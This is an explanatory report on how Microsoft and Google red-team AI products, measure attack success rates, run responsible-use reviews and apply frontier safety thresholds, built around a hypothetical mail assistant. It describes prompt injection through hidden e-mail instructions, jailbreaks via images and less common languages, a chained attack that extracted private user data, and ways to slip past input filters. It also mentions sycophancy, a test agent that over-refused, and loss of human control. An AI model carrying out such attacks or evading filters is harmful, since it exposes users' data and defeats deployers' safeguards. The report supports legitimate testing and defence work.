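Companies that own the code can repair it much faster. Microsoft fixed between 120 and 200 flaws a month from April to June, then 570 in July, 400 in August and 974 in September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Shatters Patch Tuesday Record With 974 CVE Fixes in September* (2026). In October it fixed about 1,400, more than in the whole of 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Breaks Patch Tuesday Record Again with 1400+ CVEs* (2026) attributes the surge to the company's use of AI. Some of the work has moved to customers, who have to install the updates on their own machines. Cybernews' *Microsoft fixes 1,400+ vulnerabilities in October, exceeding 2025’s annual total* (2026) reports that Microsoft has begun sorting fixes into "risk cohorts" to help customers choose what to install first.

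Before launch, customers don't have to install fixes, but the product team has a deadline. Suppose a scan of the mail assistant produces 300 findings, of which 270 are real. If each finding takes half an hour to check and each real one takes four hours to fix, the team needs 150 hours for checking and 1,080 for repairs. Ten engineers who can each spare 30 hours a week would need about four weeks. If the scanner gave clear enough evidence of each flaw to cut checking to five minutes per finding, the total would fall from 1,230 hours to 1,105, saving less than half a week. In this example, automating triage saves little time unless repairs also get faster.

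Microsoft also uses AI tools to propose fixes for Windows, find related errors elsewhere in the code and choose tests to check that a repair does not break something else. Kim wants the system to build a working attack for each flaw and run it against the proposed fix. This would automate much of the retest, although a fix that stops one attack may leave another route open, as with the file preview.

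The team could also fix the worst flaws first and leave some of the others until after launch. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic, so most flaws can probably wait a while, but nobody knows in advance which ones attackers will use. The mail assistant's file-search error should come near the top of the list, because any employee could exploit it and fixing it takes only a single check in a shared service.

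## What do AI red teams test, and how are the results measured?

AI red teams look for failures in a model's behaviour, which are harder to trace than ordinary software bugs. The mail assistant's file-search error had a cause in the code, so a developer could fix it once and confirm the repair. But the assistant might ignore hidden instructions in a stranger's e-mail on Monday and obey them on Tuesday, and no single line of code would explain why. Red teams also look for harmful answers given when nobody is attacking the system, such as cruel advice to a user in distress.

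### An exercise from target to retest

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's AI Red Team works. It recommends starting from a harm that could happen and working backwards to the ways an attacker might cause it. For the mail assistant, the team might start with "a competitor gets the sales contracts" instead of a list of known tricks. The harms depend on what the system can do and where people will use it, so the same model needs more testing if it summarises patient records than if it helps people write fiction. The model's limits also rule out some attacks. A small model that cannot read encoded text will not obey encoded instructions, so testing it for that would waste time.

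The team also decides which attacker to imitate. According to *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026), Google's AI Red Team defines who the attacker is, what they can do and what they want, then works out how they would try to get it. The team compares its ideas with recent research and with Google's plans for adding AI to products, which helps it set aside attacks that are still only theoretical.

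Microsoft's red team sometimes plays an ordinary user who causes a failure by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues think that giving harmful content to such a user is probably worse than giving it to someone who worked hard to extract it.

Microsoft describes each attack under five headings. The example in the table adapts one of its own, about an assistant that summarises e-mail.

| Heading | Meaning | Example |
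|---|---|---|
| System | The model or complete product under test | The mail assistant |
| Actor | The person the team imitates | A scammer who knows the user's address |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | The stages of the attack, the methods and the exact steps for repeating it | Send an e-mail with hidden instructions and wait for the assistant to read it |
| Weakness | What makes the attack possible | The model cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from text in a message |
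| Impact | The harm that follows | The assistant shows the user a link that installs malicious software |

Testers need rules before they attack. Google's team may attack only systems that its parent company, Alphabet, owns and manages. It may not bribe, threaten or coerce anyone. It must never touch real customer data, so it creates artificial accounts and attacks those. The testers keep a detailed log so that the company's defenders can tell the exercise from a real attack. Afterwards, both sides use the log to see what the defenders missed.

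Google's team simulates several kinds of attack. Prompt attacks, which include prompt injection and jailbreaks, use text to make a model misbehave. Training-data extraction makes a model reveal data it was trained on. Data poisoning corrupts that data before training. A backdoor makes a model misbehave only when an input contains a hidden trigger. Adversarial examples are inputs, such as slightly altered images, that a model misinterprets.

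Simple attacks often work best. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that prompts written by hand frequently did as well as methods that calculate an attack from the model's internal workings, which outsiders usually cannot see. Their team also combines weaknesses to get further. In one operation, the testers used prompts in a less common language to discover the names of a product's internal functions. They then planted instructions that made the model write a program calling those functions, and ran the program to extract private user data. They would not have found this route by testing the model alone.

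After the exercise, Google's testers write up the attack and share the report with the teams concerned. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and the product team has to fix them. The red team may then attack again, since a fix can fail against a variation of the attack or create a new problem. Microsoft went through several rounds of attacks and fixes with its Phi-3 language models.

Suppose the mail assistant's developers add a filter that blocks messages containing instructions. In the retest, the red team would try instructions written in other languages, placed in attachments or split between two e-mails. It should also send a harmless message asking the user to return a form by Friday, because a filter that blocks every request would make the assistant useless.

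### How Microsoft and Google divide the work

Microsoft has one AI red team that tests for both security flaws and harmful content. It started in 2018 and at first tested older kinds of machine learning for conventional security flaws. Google has separate teams for the two. Its AI Red Team imitates attackers who want to break into systems or steal data, while its Content Adversarial Red Team looks for harmful output, including risks to children.

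| Team | Main concern | Published volume |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft AI Red Team | Security and harmful content | More than 100 operations in 2025, 1.5 times the year before |
| Google AI Red Team | Security | No count in the accounts cited here |
| Google Content Adversarial Red Team | Harmful content | More than 350 exercises in 2025 |

The figures come from Microsoft's 2026 transparency report and Google's *Progress Report* (2026). Neither company says how much work goes into an "operation" or an "exercise", which could take an afternoon or a month, so the figures don't show that Google tests more. The number of operations also differs from the number of products tested. By October 2024, Microsoft had carried out just over 80 operations covering more than 100 products.

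The trend within each company is more informative. A year earlier, Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) listed more than 150 exercises by the content team, apparently in total, so the team has either grown a great deal or started counting smaller pieces of work. Microsoft's increase of 1.5 times is also large, but its red team still attacks only a small share of the products that go through review.

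A combined team is more likely to notice a problem that involves both security and content, such as a hidden instruction that makes the mail assistant send abuse to a colleague. Specialist teams can go deeper, but they have to share what they find. Fabian and Rosenblatt say Google's AI Red Team draws on the content testers' work and often works with the company's traditional red team. For example, the traditional team might first break into an internal system so that the AI specialists can attack a model from there.

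Google's content testers explore products by hand, without a fixed script, and use automated attacks to test more cases. To test agents, Google has built a sandbox, a closed copy of the kinds of online services an agent would use, so that a failed test cannot harm real websites. It also runs automated attacks on Chrome's agent. Security researchers write a varied set of attacks, and language models generate more from them.

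Less is public about how other companies work. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) reviewed six exercises, including tests of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It notes that industry teams do not disclose all of their methods, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a product did well because it was safe or because the test was easy.

### What Microsoft found in 100 products

In one case from Microsoft's 2025 paper, the testers examined a model that accepts both text and images. It usually refused written requests for illegal content, but it often complied when the testers put the malicious instructions in an image. The safety training had evidently covered images less well than text.

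Another product processed videos with an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used video tool. An attacker could upload a specially made file that caused the service to send requests to parts of the internal network that outsiders cannot reach. The developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network. The component checks that product teams already run might have caught this ordinary software flaw. Bullwinkel and colleagues use the case to argue that AI red teams should look for such flaws as well as AI problems.

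The third case had no attacker. The testers asked an image generator for pictures of people such as a secretary and a boss, without specifying anyone's gender, to see whether the images would reflect gender stereotypes. Because a single picture of a male boss and a female secretary would prove very little, they generated 50 images for each prompt and labelled the genders by hand.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also concluded that automation helps a team test more but cannot replace people. Microsoft's PyRIT, a free tool for attacking AI systems, can generate prompts, vary them and score the responses. People still have to decide which harms matter and judge answers that depend on culture or specialist knowledge. Testers may also have to read a lot of disturbing material, so the paper recommends letting them step away and giving them mental health support.

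Microsoft's paper already covered agents, but since January 2025 they have come to take up much more of the red team's work. The team has also developed expertise in memory poisoning and in detecting backdoors in models that anyone can download. PyRIT was built mainly for testing what models say, and Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* points out that PyRIT does not itself run agents or use their tools. In November 2025, Microsoft extended a related product, the AI Red Teaming Agent, to agents (Microsoft, 2025).

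Attackers have begun to use agents too. Fabian (2026), in *The Evolving Role of the Red Team*, warns that an attacking agent may finish its work before a human analyst has read the first alert. He advises red teams to build attacking agents of their own, using them first for one part of an exercise, such as reconnaissance, and adding another part each time. These agents would test whether a company's defences react fast enough, which human attackers are too slow to test.

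Bullwinkel and colleagues predicted in their paper that better engineering would largely contain prompt injection, as it has the buffer overflow, a memory error that was a major problem in the early 2000s. This had not happened by June 2026, when prompt injection was still the most reliable way into the agents Microsoft tested.

### Finding a failure and measuring how often it happens

Red teaming is good at finding failures that nobody had thought of. A single success proves that an attack is possible, and the product team can start work on it, but it does not show how common the failure is. To measure that, testers have to repeat a defined test many times and count the results. Google calls this evaluation, and says that it mainly covers known risks, while red teaming covers both known and unknown ones.

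The two kinds of work inform each other. Microsoft's red team, for example, wondered whether a persuasive model could run scams, which existing tests did not measure. It connected a jailbroken model to speech software and built a system that could talk a victim through a scam aloud. Once a team finds a danger like this, it can write a standard test for it and use that test to compare later models.

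Repeated tests can give false comfort if there are too few of them. Suppose testers send the mail assistant 300 hostile e-mails and it obeys none. If it actually obeys a proportion *p* of such e-mails, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^300, which is about 5 percent when *p* is 1 percent. The testers can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 1 percent, but they cannot rule out a rate just under that.

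Even a 1 percent failure rate matters, because attackers can try more than once. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. Sending 100 e-mails costs almost nothing. The assistant could therefore pass a test of 300 attacks and still be more likely than not to fail at least once against someone who sends 100 e-mails.

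The testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure to bring the upper limit down to 0.1 percent. An attacker sending 100 e-mails would then have at most about a 10 percent chance of success. A machine can manage that many tests, but the process is slow if people have to read every result.

Both calculations depend on assumptions that often fail. The 300 e-mails have to resemble what real attackers would send, and attackers change their methods when the old ones stop working. The attempts also may not be independent. Suppose testers have 100 different attacks, and 1 percent of attempts succeed on average. If each attack works 1 percent of the time, repeating any one of them 100 times will probably succeed at least once. But if one attack always works and the other 99 never do, repeating an attack doesn't help, and the attacker has to find the one that works. The average success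 rate is the same in both cases, so a report should also show how the results vary between attacks.

### Why attack success rates can mislead

Red teams often summarise their results as an attack success rate, the share of attacks that get a system to misbehave. Companies and researchers compare these rates to claim that one model is safer than another or that a fix has worked. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Microsoft Research, shows that many such comparisons do not support the conclusions people draw from them.

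One problem is that researchers count success in different ways. In a published comparison of two jailbreak methods, a new method succeeded 89 percent of the time and an older one 31 percent. But the older method was scored on a single response to each request, while the new one was scored on the most promising of 392. Even an attack that works 1 percent of the time has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The figures are therefore weak evidence of which method is better.

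Chouldechova and colleagues also tested the effect of repetition alone. They took 160 plain requests from another study and, without using a jailbreak, gave each one to a model 50 times with the randomness of its answers increased. At least one answer counted as harmful for 83 percent of the requests. In the original study, the best of the 17 jailbreak methods had scored 88 percent on the same model. The two experiments used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but much of the jailbreak's apparent success may have come from having many tries.

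Another problem is that some of the "harmful" requests in these tests are harmless. The 160 requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. The original study reported that attacks on two OpenAI models succeeded most often in the category for political activities. Of the ten requests in that category, Chouldechova and colleagues found one that a model could not answer without clearly breaking OpenAI's policy, seven that were borderline and two that were fine. Answering harmless requests makes a model's safety score worse, so a developer who trains it to refuse them will improve the score while making the product worse.

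The third problem is the judge. People cannot read millions of responses, so testers often have a language model decide which ones are harmful. If the judge makes different mistakes on different systems, it can make equally safe systems look unequal. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each produce harmful responses half the time and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on both. For 1,000 responses, their figures work out as follows:

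| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that are really harmful | 500 | 500 |
| Harmful responses the judge flags | 380 | 450 |
| Harmless responses the judge flags | 80 | 150 |
| Measured attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

System B looks much worse only because the judge is quicker to flag its responses. Researchers saw this kind of error when they tested Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model. Their judges often mistook one of its safe behaviours for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

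A team that knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. It subtracts the false-alarm rate from the measured rate, then divides the result by the share of harmful responses the judge catches minus the false-alarm rate. This gives (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5 for System A and (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5 for System B. To get the error rates, people have to label a sample of responses from each system. Chouldechova and colleagues say that jailbreak studies rarely report these rates separately.

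Judges are especially unreliable for measuring rare failures. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 responses are harmful, and the judge classifies 90 percent of both the harmful and the harmless ones correctly. It will flag 9 harmful responses and 99 harmless ones, so the measured rate will be almost 11 percent when the true rate is 1 percent. The team should not publish the 11 percent figure, but the judge is still useful for sorting, because a person can read the 108 flagged responses much faster than all 1,000.

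A 90 percent accuracy rate is a realistic or even generous estimate for an AI judge. Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT* reports that the company's AI judges typically agreed with human reviewers 80 to 90 percent of the time, and that the reviewers agreed with each other about 90 percent of the time. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from unclear rules. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, AI judges do well on simple matters such as hate speech but are less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where only an expert can tell whether an answer is dangerous.

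Results are sometimes easier to judge for agents, because ordinary code can check what they did. For example, it can check the record of sent messages to see whether the mail assistant sent the contracts to a stranger. Teams should test actions this way whenever they can and keep AI judges for questions of tone or content.

Microsoft's 2026 transparency report acknowledges "significant validity gaps" in common red-team metrics and AI judges, but says only that tests of Copilot Cowork showed "a higher degree of resistance" to attack. It doesn't give a success rate, the number of attempts, or a baseline for comparison, so readers cannot apply any of the researchers' checks to the result.

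### Turning findings into regression tests

A regression test checks that a fixed problem has not come back. AI products need many of these tests because a new model or a small change to the instructions can undo an earlier fix. In May 2026 Microsoft released RAMPART, a free tool that turns red-team findings into tests that run automatically whenever developers change the code. Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents* reports that the company had already used it internally.

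Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) explains how RAMPART tests an AI agent. An engineer writes a test based on the threat model or a red-team finding and connects it to the agent. RAMPART supplies the attack, runs the agent and checks what the agent did, including which tools it used. The product team owns the tests and treats a failure like any other bug. RAMPART's coverage is most mature for indirect prompt injection, so the hostile e-mail to the mail assistant would be a natural first test.

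Because a model's behaviour varies, RAMPART can run the same test several times and require a minimum pass rate. Microsoft gives the example of an action that must be safe in at least 80 percent of runs. That threshold might be acceptable for a minor fault in tone, but an assistant that leaks contracts in one run out of five is not fit to release. A small number of runs also makes the result unreliable. An agent that is safe only 70 percent of the time has about a 38 percent chance of reaching the 80 percent threshold in a ten-run test. For serious failures, the team could run a few trials after every change to catch obvious problems, then several thousand before release.

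ASSERT, which Microsoft (2026) announced on 2 June, starts from a written policy instead of a known attack. A language model turns the policy into a detailed list of acceptable and unacceptable behaviours, which experts can edit. ASSERT then generates test conversations, runs them on the product and records each step the agent takes. An AI judge scores the results and cites the rule behind each verdict.

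In Microsoft's example, a travel-planning agent has to stay within the user's budget and ignore instructions hidden in search results. It was tested in only five scenarios, and it broke the policy in three (60 percent) and refused too much in two (40 percent). A single overall score would not have shown both kinds of failure, and a developer who made the agent stricter to fix the violations might have increased the refusals.

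Microsoft compared ASSERT with an in-house alternative on five kinds of behaviour and three models. ASSERT covered about 1.2 times as much of the intended behaviour and produced about 1.5 times as many cases worth inspecting. These gains are modest and come from the company's own test. Microsoft does not say how many of the failures users later encountered would have appeared in either set of cases. It warns that vague policies produce vague tests, that artificial conversations can miss problems that arise only in real use, and that a good result is not proof of compliance.

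Regression tests also become less informative over time, because developers see them every day and adjust the product until it passes, while attackers look for other weaknesses. A red team therefore has to keep supplying new attacks, and it is wise to hold some back from the developers until the final check. Google also runs regression tests after launch and checks whether a problem in one application has appeared in others.

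### When companies bring in outside testers

Internal teams cannot know every language or specialist field. Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, and found that English-only safety training carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. Bullwinkel and colleagues caution that this may not hold for languages with much less text online. A tester who does not speak the language may also miss an insult or threat that a local reader would recognise.

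Companies therefore use outsiders mainly where a risk is new, severe or highly specialised. In the year covered by its 2026 report, Microsoft worked with ten firms that have general expertise in AI risk and red teaming, and with eight firms and government research institutes on severe risks such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Its agreements with government institutes in the United States and Britain let evaluators with national security expertise examine its models. Microsoft says in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) that it and its American partners will also develop shared datasets and more reproducible methods for adversarial testing.

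In July 2026 Microsoft added the External Red Team Alliance. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* describes two parts: gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents, and a network of specialists who can join red-team operations directly. The gifts are small. *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026) reports that the University of Washington received $25,000; 18 gifts of that size would total $450,000. The laboratories can spend the money on any research they choose. This protects their independence, but it also means that the gifts do not pay for checks on any particular Microsoft product.

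Google gives outside evaluators, including Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, access to its most advanced models. According to Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the outside evaluators of Gemini 1.5 designed their own tests and reported to Google's internal team and its governance groups. Some worked full-time and others one or two days a week. Their results ranged from written impressions of the model to statistics from automated attacks. Google also rewards outsiders who report flaws in its AI products and takes part in live hacking events.

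Most of this outside work tests models rather than the products built on them. An institute might spend weeks testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon and never see the mail assistant that uses it. The mail assistant's developers would more likely hire a security firm to attack the finished product, or a specialist in the languages its customers write in. They should give that tester the same tools and permissions the released version will have, because testing the model without file search and the ability to send mail could not show whether a stranger can steal the contracts.

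## What do responsible-use reviewers check that security engineers do not?

A product can pass every security test and still hurt people. Suppose the mail assistant keeps strangers out, respects every file permission and ignores hidden instructions. A manager who has to cut three jobs asks it to read the messages her team has sent her and rank everyone by commitment. The assistant ranks last a man who stopped answering mail in the evenings after his daughter was born, and he loses his job. The manager had the right to read those messages, so a security engineer would have nothing to report.

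Security engineers look mainly for ways people could gain access or powers they should not have, while responsible-use reviewers look for harm that happens when people use a product as intended, misuse it without breaking in, or trust it when it is wrong. Microsoft's *Principles and approach* lists six principles for its AI products: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Only one of these mentions security. For the mail assistant, inclusiveness might mean that blind users can operate it with a screen reader, and transparency might mean that people who receive its replies know software wrote them.

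Some of these harms show up only across many answers. If the assistant is less generous to customers with foreign-sounding names, each reply may still look reasonable on its own. Testers could send it the same complaints under two names and count how often it offers a refund. A gap between refund rates of 30 percent and 24 percent would be very unlikely to arise by chance with 1,000 complaints under each name, but with 100 under each, chance would produce a gap that large about a third of the time.

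### Which uses Microsoft treats as sensitive

Microsoft's Sensitive Uses team reviews a product if its foreseeable use or misuse meets any of three criteria. Microsoft gives an example of each:

- It could have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as with a system that decides who gets healthcare first.
- It could cause significant physical or psychological injury, as with a system that warns factory workers of danger.
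- It could restrict or undermine human rights, as with cameras that use AI to analyse crowds and could limit people's freedom to assemble.

Because the criteria include the words "foreseeable" and "misuse", a product team cannot avoid review by saying that it never meant anyone to rank employees with the mail assistant. But read literally, the criteria would cover nearly every general-purpose product, since someone could use any writing tool to draft an unfair dismissal letter. Microsoft evidently reads them more narrowly, because most of its generative AI releases never go to the review team. That team has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019, including more than 450 in the year to June 2026.

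Nearly 30 percent of that year's cases, about 135, were systems that Microsoft built for particular customers. About a fifth of those were for healthcare and life sciences, and a tenth for financial services. Custom work needs this attention because the same model can write advertisements for one customer and help another decide who gets a loan.

In an April 2025 report to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, Microsoft described two other categories of use. Restricted uses are those on which it places specific limits. Unsupported uses are foreseeable ones that the developers did not design or test the product for, or that the company advises customers to avoid. Ranking employees could be listed as an unsupported use of the mail assistant, but a manager in a hurry is unlikely to read the list, so it would be safer to make the assistant refuse.

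New products can also cause harms that no existing rule covers. In 2025 Microsoft set up an Emerging Technologies programme to give early advice on capabilities such as memory and agents that operate a computer. The company has since written a Sensitive Interactions Policy for products that hold open-ended conversations and remember their users. A lonely user can come to depend on such a product without any security breach, and may still rate it highly. Under the policy, product teams must use techniques that keep the AI from acting like a person and set limits that help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger protection for young people.

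### Copilot Cowork: which actions need approval

The reviewers of Copilot Cowork, the Microsoft agent that resembles the mail assistant, worried about ordinary unreliability as well as attacks and harmful content. The product team therefore also tested whether Cowork stayed on task and based its work on relevant material.

The team then added to the protections already in Microsoft 365. Microsoft says users must approve every action that sends or changes content, unless they gave permission in the original request. This exception makes Cowork much more convenient but weakens the protection. If a user writes "answer this morning's customer questions", Cowork might reasonably treat that as permission to send 40 replies that the user never sees. A stricter design could accept advance permission only for a named recipient or a fixed number of messages.

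Two other changes have little to do with security. Cowork refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance or to profile people by protected characteristics such as race or religion, so it should turn down the manager's request for a ranking. It also labels its output as AI-assisted. These protections could also fail. The manager might ask for "a summary of who replied to my messages after six o'clock", which doesn't judge anyone's performance but would give her much the same list.

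Microsoft released Cowork to customers in an early-access programme in late March 2026 and to everyone else in June. It says the delay let the team find problems in real use and confirm that the safeguards worked, but doesn't describe any problems it found. Early-access customers probably expect more mistakes than later users do, and may check the agent's work more carefully.

### Copilot Health: answers that lack context

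Microsoft's Copilot Health lets people ask health questions and add their medical records and data from devices such as smartwatches. The reviewers and the product team mainly feared that it would rely on poor sources, such as an unknown person's blog, or answer before it had enough information. In Microsoft's example, a user asks about calf pain without mentioning a recent long-haul flight. The cause may be a strained muscle, but after a long flight it could be a blood clot, which can kill. An answer about muscle strain might be medically accurate and still lead the user to stay at home.

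The team ran large automated tests that clinical and safety experts helped design. More than 250 licensed clinicians from over two dozen countries, along with members of the public, also judged the product's clarity, tone, helpfulness and safety. The product now favours sources that meet published criteria from the National Academy of Medicine, an American advisory body. For more than 500 common conditions and treatments, it shows information cards written by Harvard Health. With the user's consent, it also asks follow-up questions, such as how long a symptom has lasted.

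In May 2026 Microsoft opened the product to selected adults in the United States, the same kind of people it had consulted in its user research. This limit was sensible because Microsoft had less evidence about how teenagers or people in other health systems would use the advice.

Microsoft does not report how often the clinicians found an unsafe answer, or how often the product now asks about the flight. Answers based on good sources can still be unsafe, because a model can misread a source or apply it to the wrong patient. Testers could measure the second problem by inventing 500 cases, leaving one crucial fact out of each, and counting how often the product asks for it. They would also need to count unnecessary questions, because a worried user who has to answer 15 of them may give up.

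### The MAI-Image models: testing with and without filters

Microsoft launched MAI-Image-1 in autumn 2025 and MAI-Image-2 in spring 2026. Both models make pictures from written descriptions. Their developers were most concerned about explicit violence, nudity and the safety of children. They began by removing harmful pictures from the training data so that the models would be less able to produce realistic versions of them.

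The testers first tried MAI-Image-1 without filters, and it produced some harmful pictures, especially in response to jailbreaks. This step shows how much the product depends on its filters and what an attacker who gets past them could obtain. The testers then turned on separate filters for the user's request and the finished picture. They ran their own hostile prompts, found some doubtful results and added more detectors before testing the complete system on a public benchmark. Microsoft describes the pictures that still got through as highly ambiguous.

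Finally, the testers checked child safety and found that the model sometimes drew children even when the prompt didn't mention them, as with "people jumping on a trampoline". Most such pictures are innocent, but the model might also add children to an unsuitable scene. The team made the filter more sensitive and accepted that it would block more harmless pictures.

The table illustrates this kind of choice with invented figures for 100,000 requests, 100 of which would lead to a worrying picture.

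| Filter setting | Worrying pictures blocked | Worrying pictures missed | Harmless pictures blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Strict | 98 | 2 | 5,000 |

The strict setting stops eight additional worrying pictures but also blocks 4,000 additional harmless ones, or 500 for each worrying picture stopped. Some parents would be unable to make a birthday card. Blocking that many harmless pictures is reasonable to prevent sexual images of children, but would be excessive to prevent mildly rude cartoons. Security engineers face similar choices when they tune a scanner, but responsible-use reviewers also have to judge how bad each kind of harm is, and people disagree about that.

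MAI-Image-2 used the same basic safeguards. People looked at more than 2,000 of its pictures and found what Microsoft calls "a very small number" that were potentially harmful, such as a fully clothed child crying and holding a toy. Microsoft rated the risk as low. If the number was two, the rate was about 0.1 percent, and a service that made a million similar pictures a day would produce about 1,000 potentially harmful ones. That might be acceptable if they were all as mild as the example, but readers need both the rate and the severity to judge. Microsoft also says its safety system blocked all sexualised content involving children, but doesn't say how many attempts the testers made.

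The Cowork and Health accounts also lack failure rates from before and after the changes. Microsoft has a fair reason to be cautious about such numbers. In its 2025 report to the OECD, it warned that many popular benchmarks translate poorly to real use. Microsoft could still publish the rates with that warning attached, as researchers do.

### Google's rules for content

Google's published account starts with its content safety policies, which set out what a product may produce. They cover areas such as child safety, dangerous content, sexual content and medical information. Google tests its models and products against these policies with large-scale evaluations and red teaming.

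In Microsoft's large content evaluations, one AI model plays a hostile user and an AI judge scores the conversations. In 2024 Microsoft extended these tests to election information and the copying of song lyrics, news, recipes and code, which security engineers would not normally check.

The policy has to be precise before anyone can test it. For example, a rule against dangerous medical advice does little to help a judge decide whether a nurse may ask about the maximum dose of a painkiller.

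If a product breaks the policies, Google can retrain the model, add filters or give the model extra instructions in certain situations. It can also ground answers in its search results. Google releases products gradually across countries and languages to allow time for safety work, and applies stricter protections to users under 18. Experts then review AI launches against the company's AI Principles. Google says Gemini 3, launched in November 2025, had the most comprehensive safety evaluations of any Google model so far and was less prone to sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The progress report gives no figures for the improvement.

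Content rules can miss harmful uses. The ranking of employees could be polite, free of slurs and accurate about what each message said, so it might not break any content policy. Microsoft's criteria would be more likely to catch it because they concern what happens to the person. A list of sensitive uses, however, can miss abuse in a product that nobody thought was sensitive, so a company needs content rules as well. Google's expert reviews may well consider uses too, but its report gives little detail about what the experts look for.

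Personal data makes content harder to judge, because an answer that is fine for one user can harm another. A tip about skipping meals could be dangerous for someone whose messages mention an eating disorder. Google's Personal Intelligence feature lets its Gemini app draw on other data about the user. Google created a team to test new systems like this one, and the team has built evaluations that take the user's context into account. Users choose whether to connect each new source of data and can hold conversations without personalisation.

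### Why a safe model does not make a safe product

The mail assistant's developers would probably use a language model that had already passed a separate review, rather than build their own. Google and Microsoft both review models separately from the products built on them, because each review covers things the other cannot.

Model reviewers do not know every product that will use the model, so they must consider a wide range of harms. For MAI-Thinking-1, a general-purpose model, Microsoft's developers listed harmful content, cyber misuse and risks from agents, a broader set than for the image models. They gave it to selected customers first and opened a public preview in August 2026. Product reviewers know who the users are and what the software can access. They can find out that the mail assistant ranks employees, but they lack the time and expertise to test whether its model could help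 someone build a weapon.

Companies have written rules, called frontier frameworks, for testing their most capable models for abilities that could lead to severe harm. These tests usually measure "uplift", meaning how much more someone can do with the model than without it. Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework describes controlled trials in which one group attempts a task with the model and another attempts it with existing tools such as internet search.

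A model's measured uplift depends on which existing tools the comparison group may use. Suppose 10 percent of people can complete a dangerous task without AI, 30 percent can do it with a free, downloadable model, and 35 percent can do it with the company's new model. The uplift is 25 percentage points compared with no AI, but 5 compared with the free model. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its misuse thresholds by comparison with a world without generative AI. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) considers how much a model adds to the tools already available, including free models. Under Microsoft's method, a new model can look less risky simply because other companies have released dangerous ones.

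The companies also set different thresholds for requiring special safeguards or further review, and the table paraphrases them. The weapons are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Company | Weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe harm | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe harm |
| Microsoft ("high" risk) | Meaningfully helps an expert to make a new kind of weapon, or someone with a general science education to make a known one | Meaningfully helps someone with low to medium skill to carry out highly disruptive attacks |
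| Amazon | Enables a non-expert to make and use a weapon reliably | Enables a moderately skilled person to find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them |

A model that helped an experienced chemist design a new weapon, but was no use to a beginner, would cross Microsoft's threshold and stay below Amazon's. So when two companies announce that a model is "below the threshold", they may mean different things.

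Cyber thresholds are especially awkward because the ability they cover also has a legitimate use. Systems such as MDASH find unknown flaws so that developers can fix them, and a model without this ability would be a poor scanner. Companies therefore have to control who uses the ability and for what, which is harder than removing it.

All three companies try to find out what a model can do at its best before they judge its safeguards. Amazon runs "maximal capability evaluations" first and then tests whether its protections prevent misuse. Microsoft begins with general benchmarks in areas such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering. If a model does very well, testers examine it more closely, sometimes with extra training or tools to bring out its full ability. Microsoft will release a model rated high or critical only if safeguards bring the rating down to medium or low,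 and it says it will pause development if it cannot achieve that. It has not yet set levels for two of the dangers it tracks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation.

Google adds an earlier warning, called an alert threshold. Suppose its experts think a model would be dangerous once it could complete eight out of ten difficult hacking tasks. They might set the alert at five, because the model could improve a lot before anyone tests it thoroughly again. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an outside summary of Google's documentation, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the "Critical Capability Level", the dangerous level itself. Google kept its safeguards active and released the model.

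After an alert, Google examines how close the model is to the critical level. It may then add safeguards, or raise the alert threshold if it thinks the model is still far from dangerous. Raising the threshold makes some sense because people ignore an alarm that never stops, but it also means the company can respond to a warning by loosening the standard that triggered it.

A model can exceed the critical level and still be released. For weapons and cyberattacks, Google requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. When judging that risk, Google may consider whether another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker protection. This is reasonable for a single release, but if every company does the same, the least careful one sets the standard for all. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis".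 Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes the April 2026 version as better than the previous one but still reliant on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

Product teams can also change a model after its review. Microsoft repeats its first round of tests if further training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. The mail assistant's developers would use far less to teach the model a company's writing style. But even modest training could weaken the model's refusals, so the product team should rerun the content tests on the version it plans to ship.

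### What the EU AI Act requires before release

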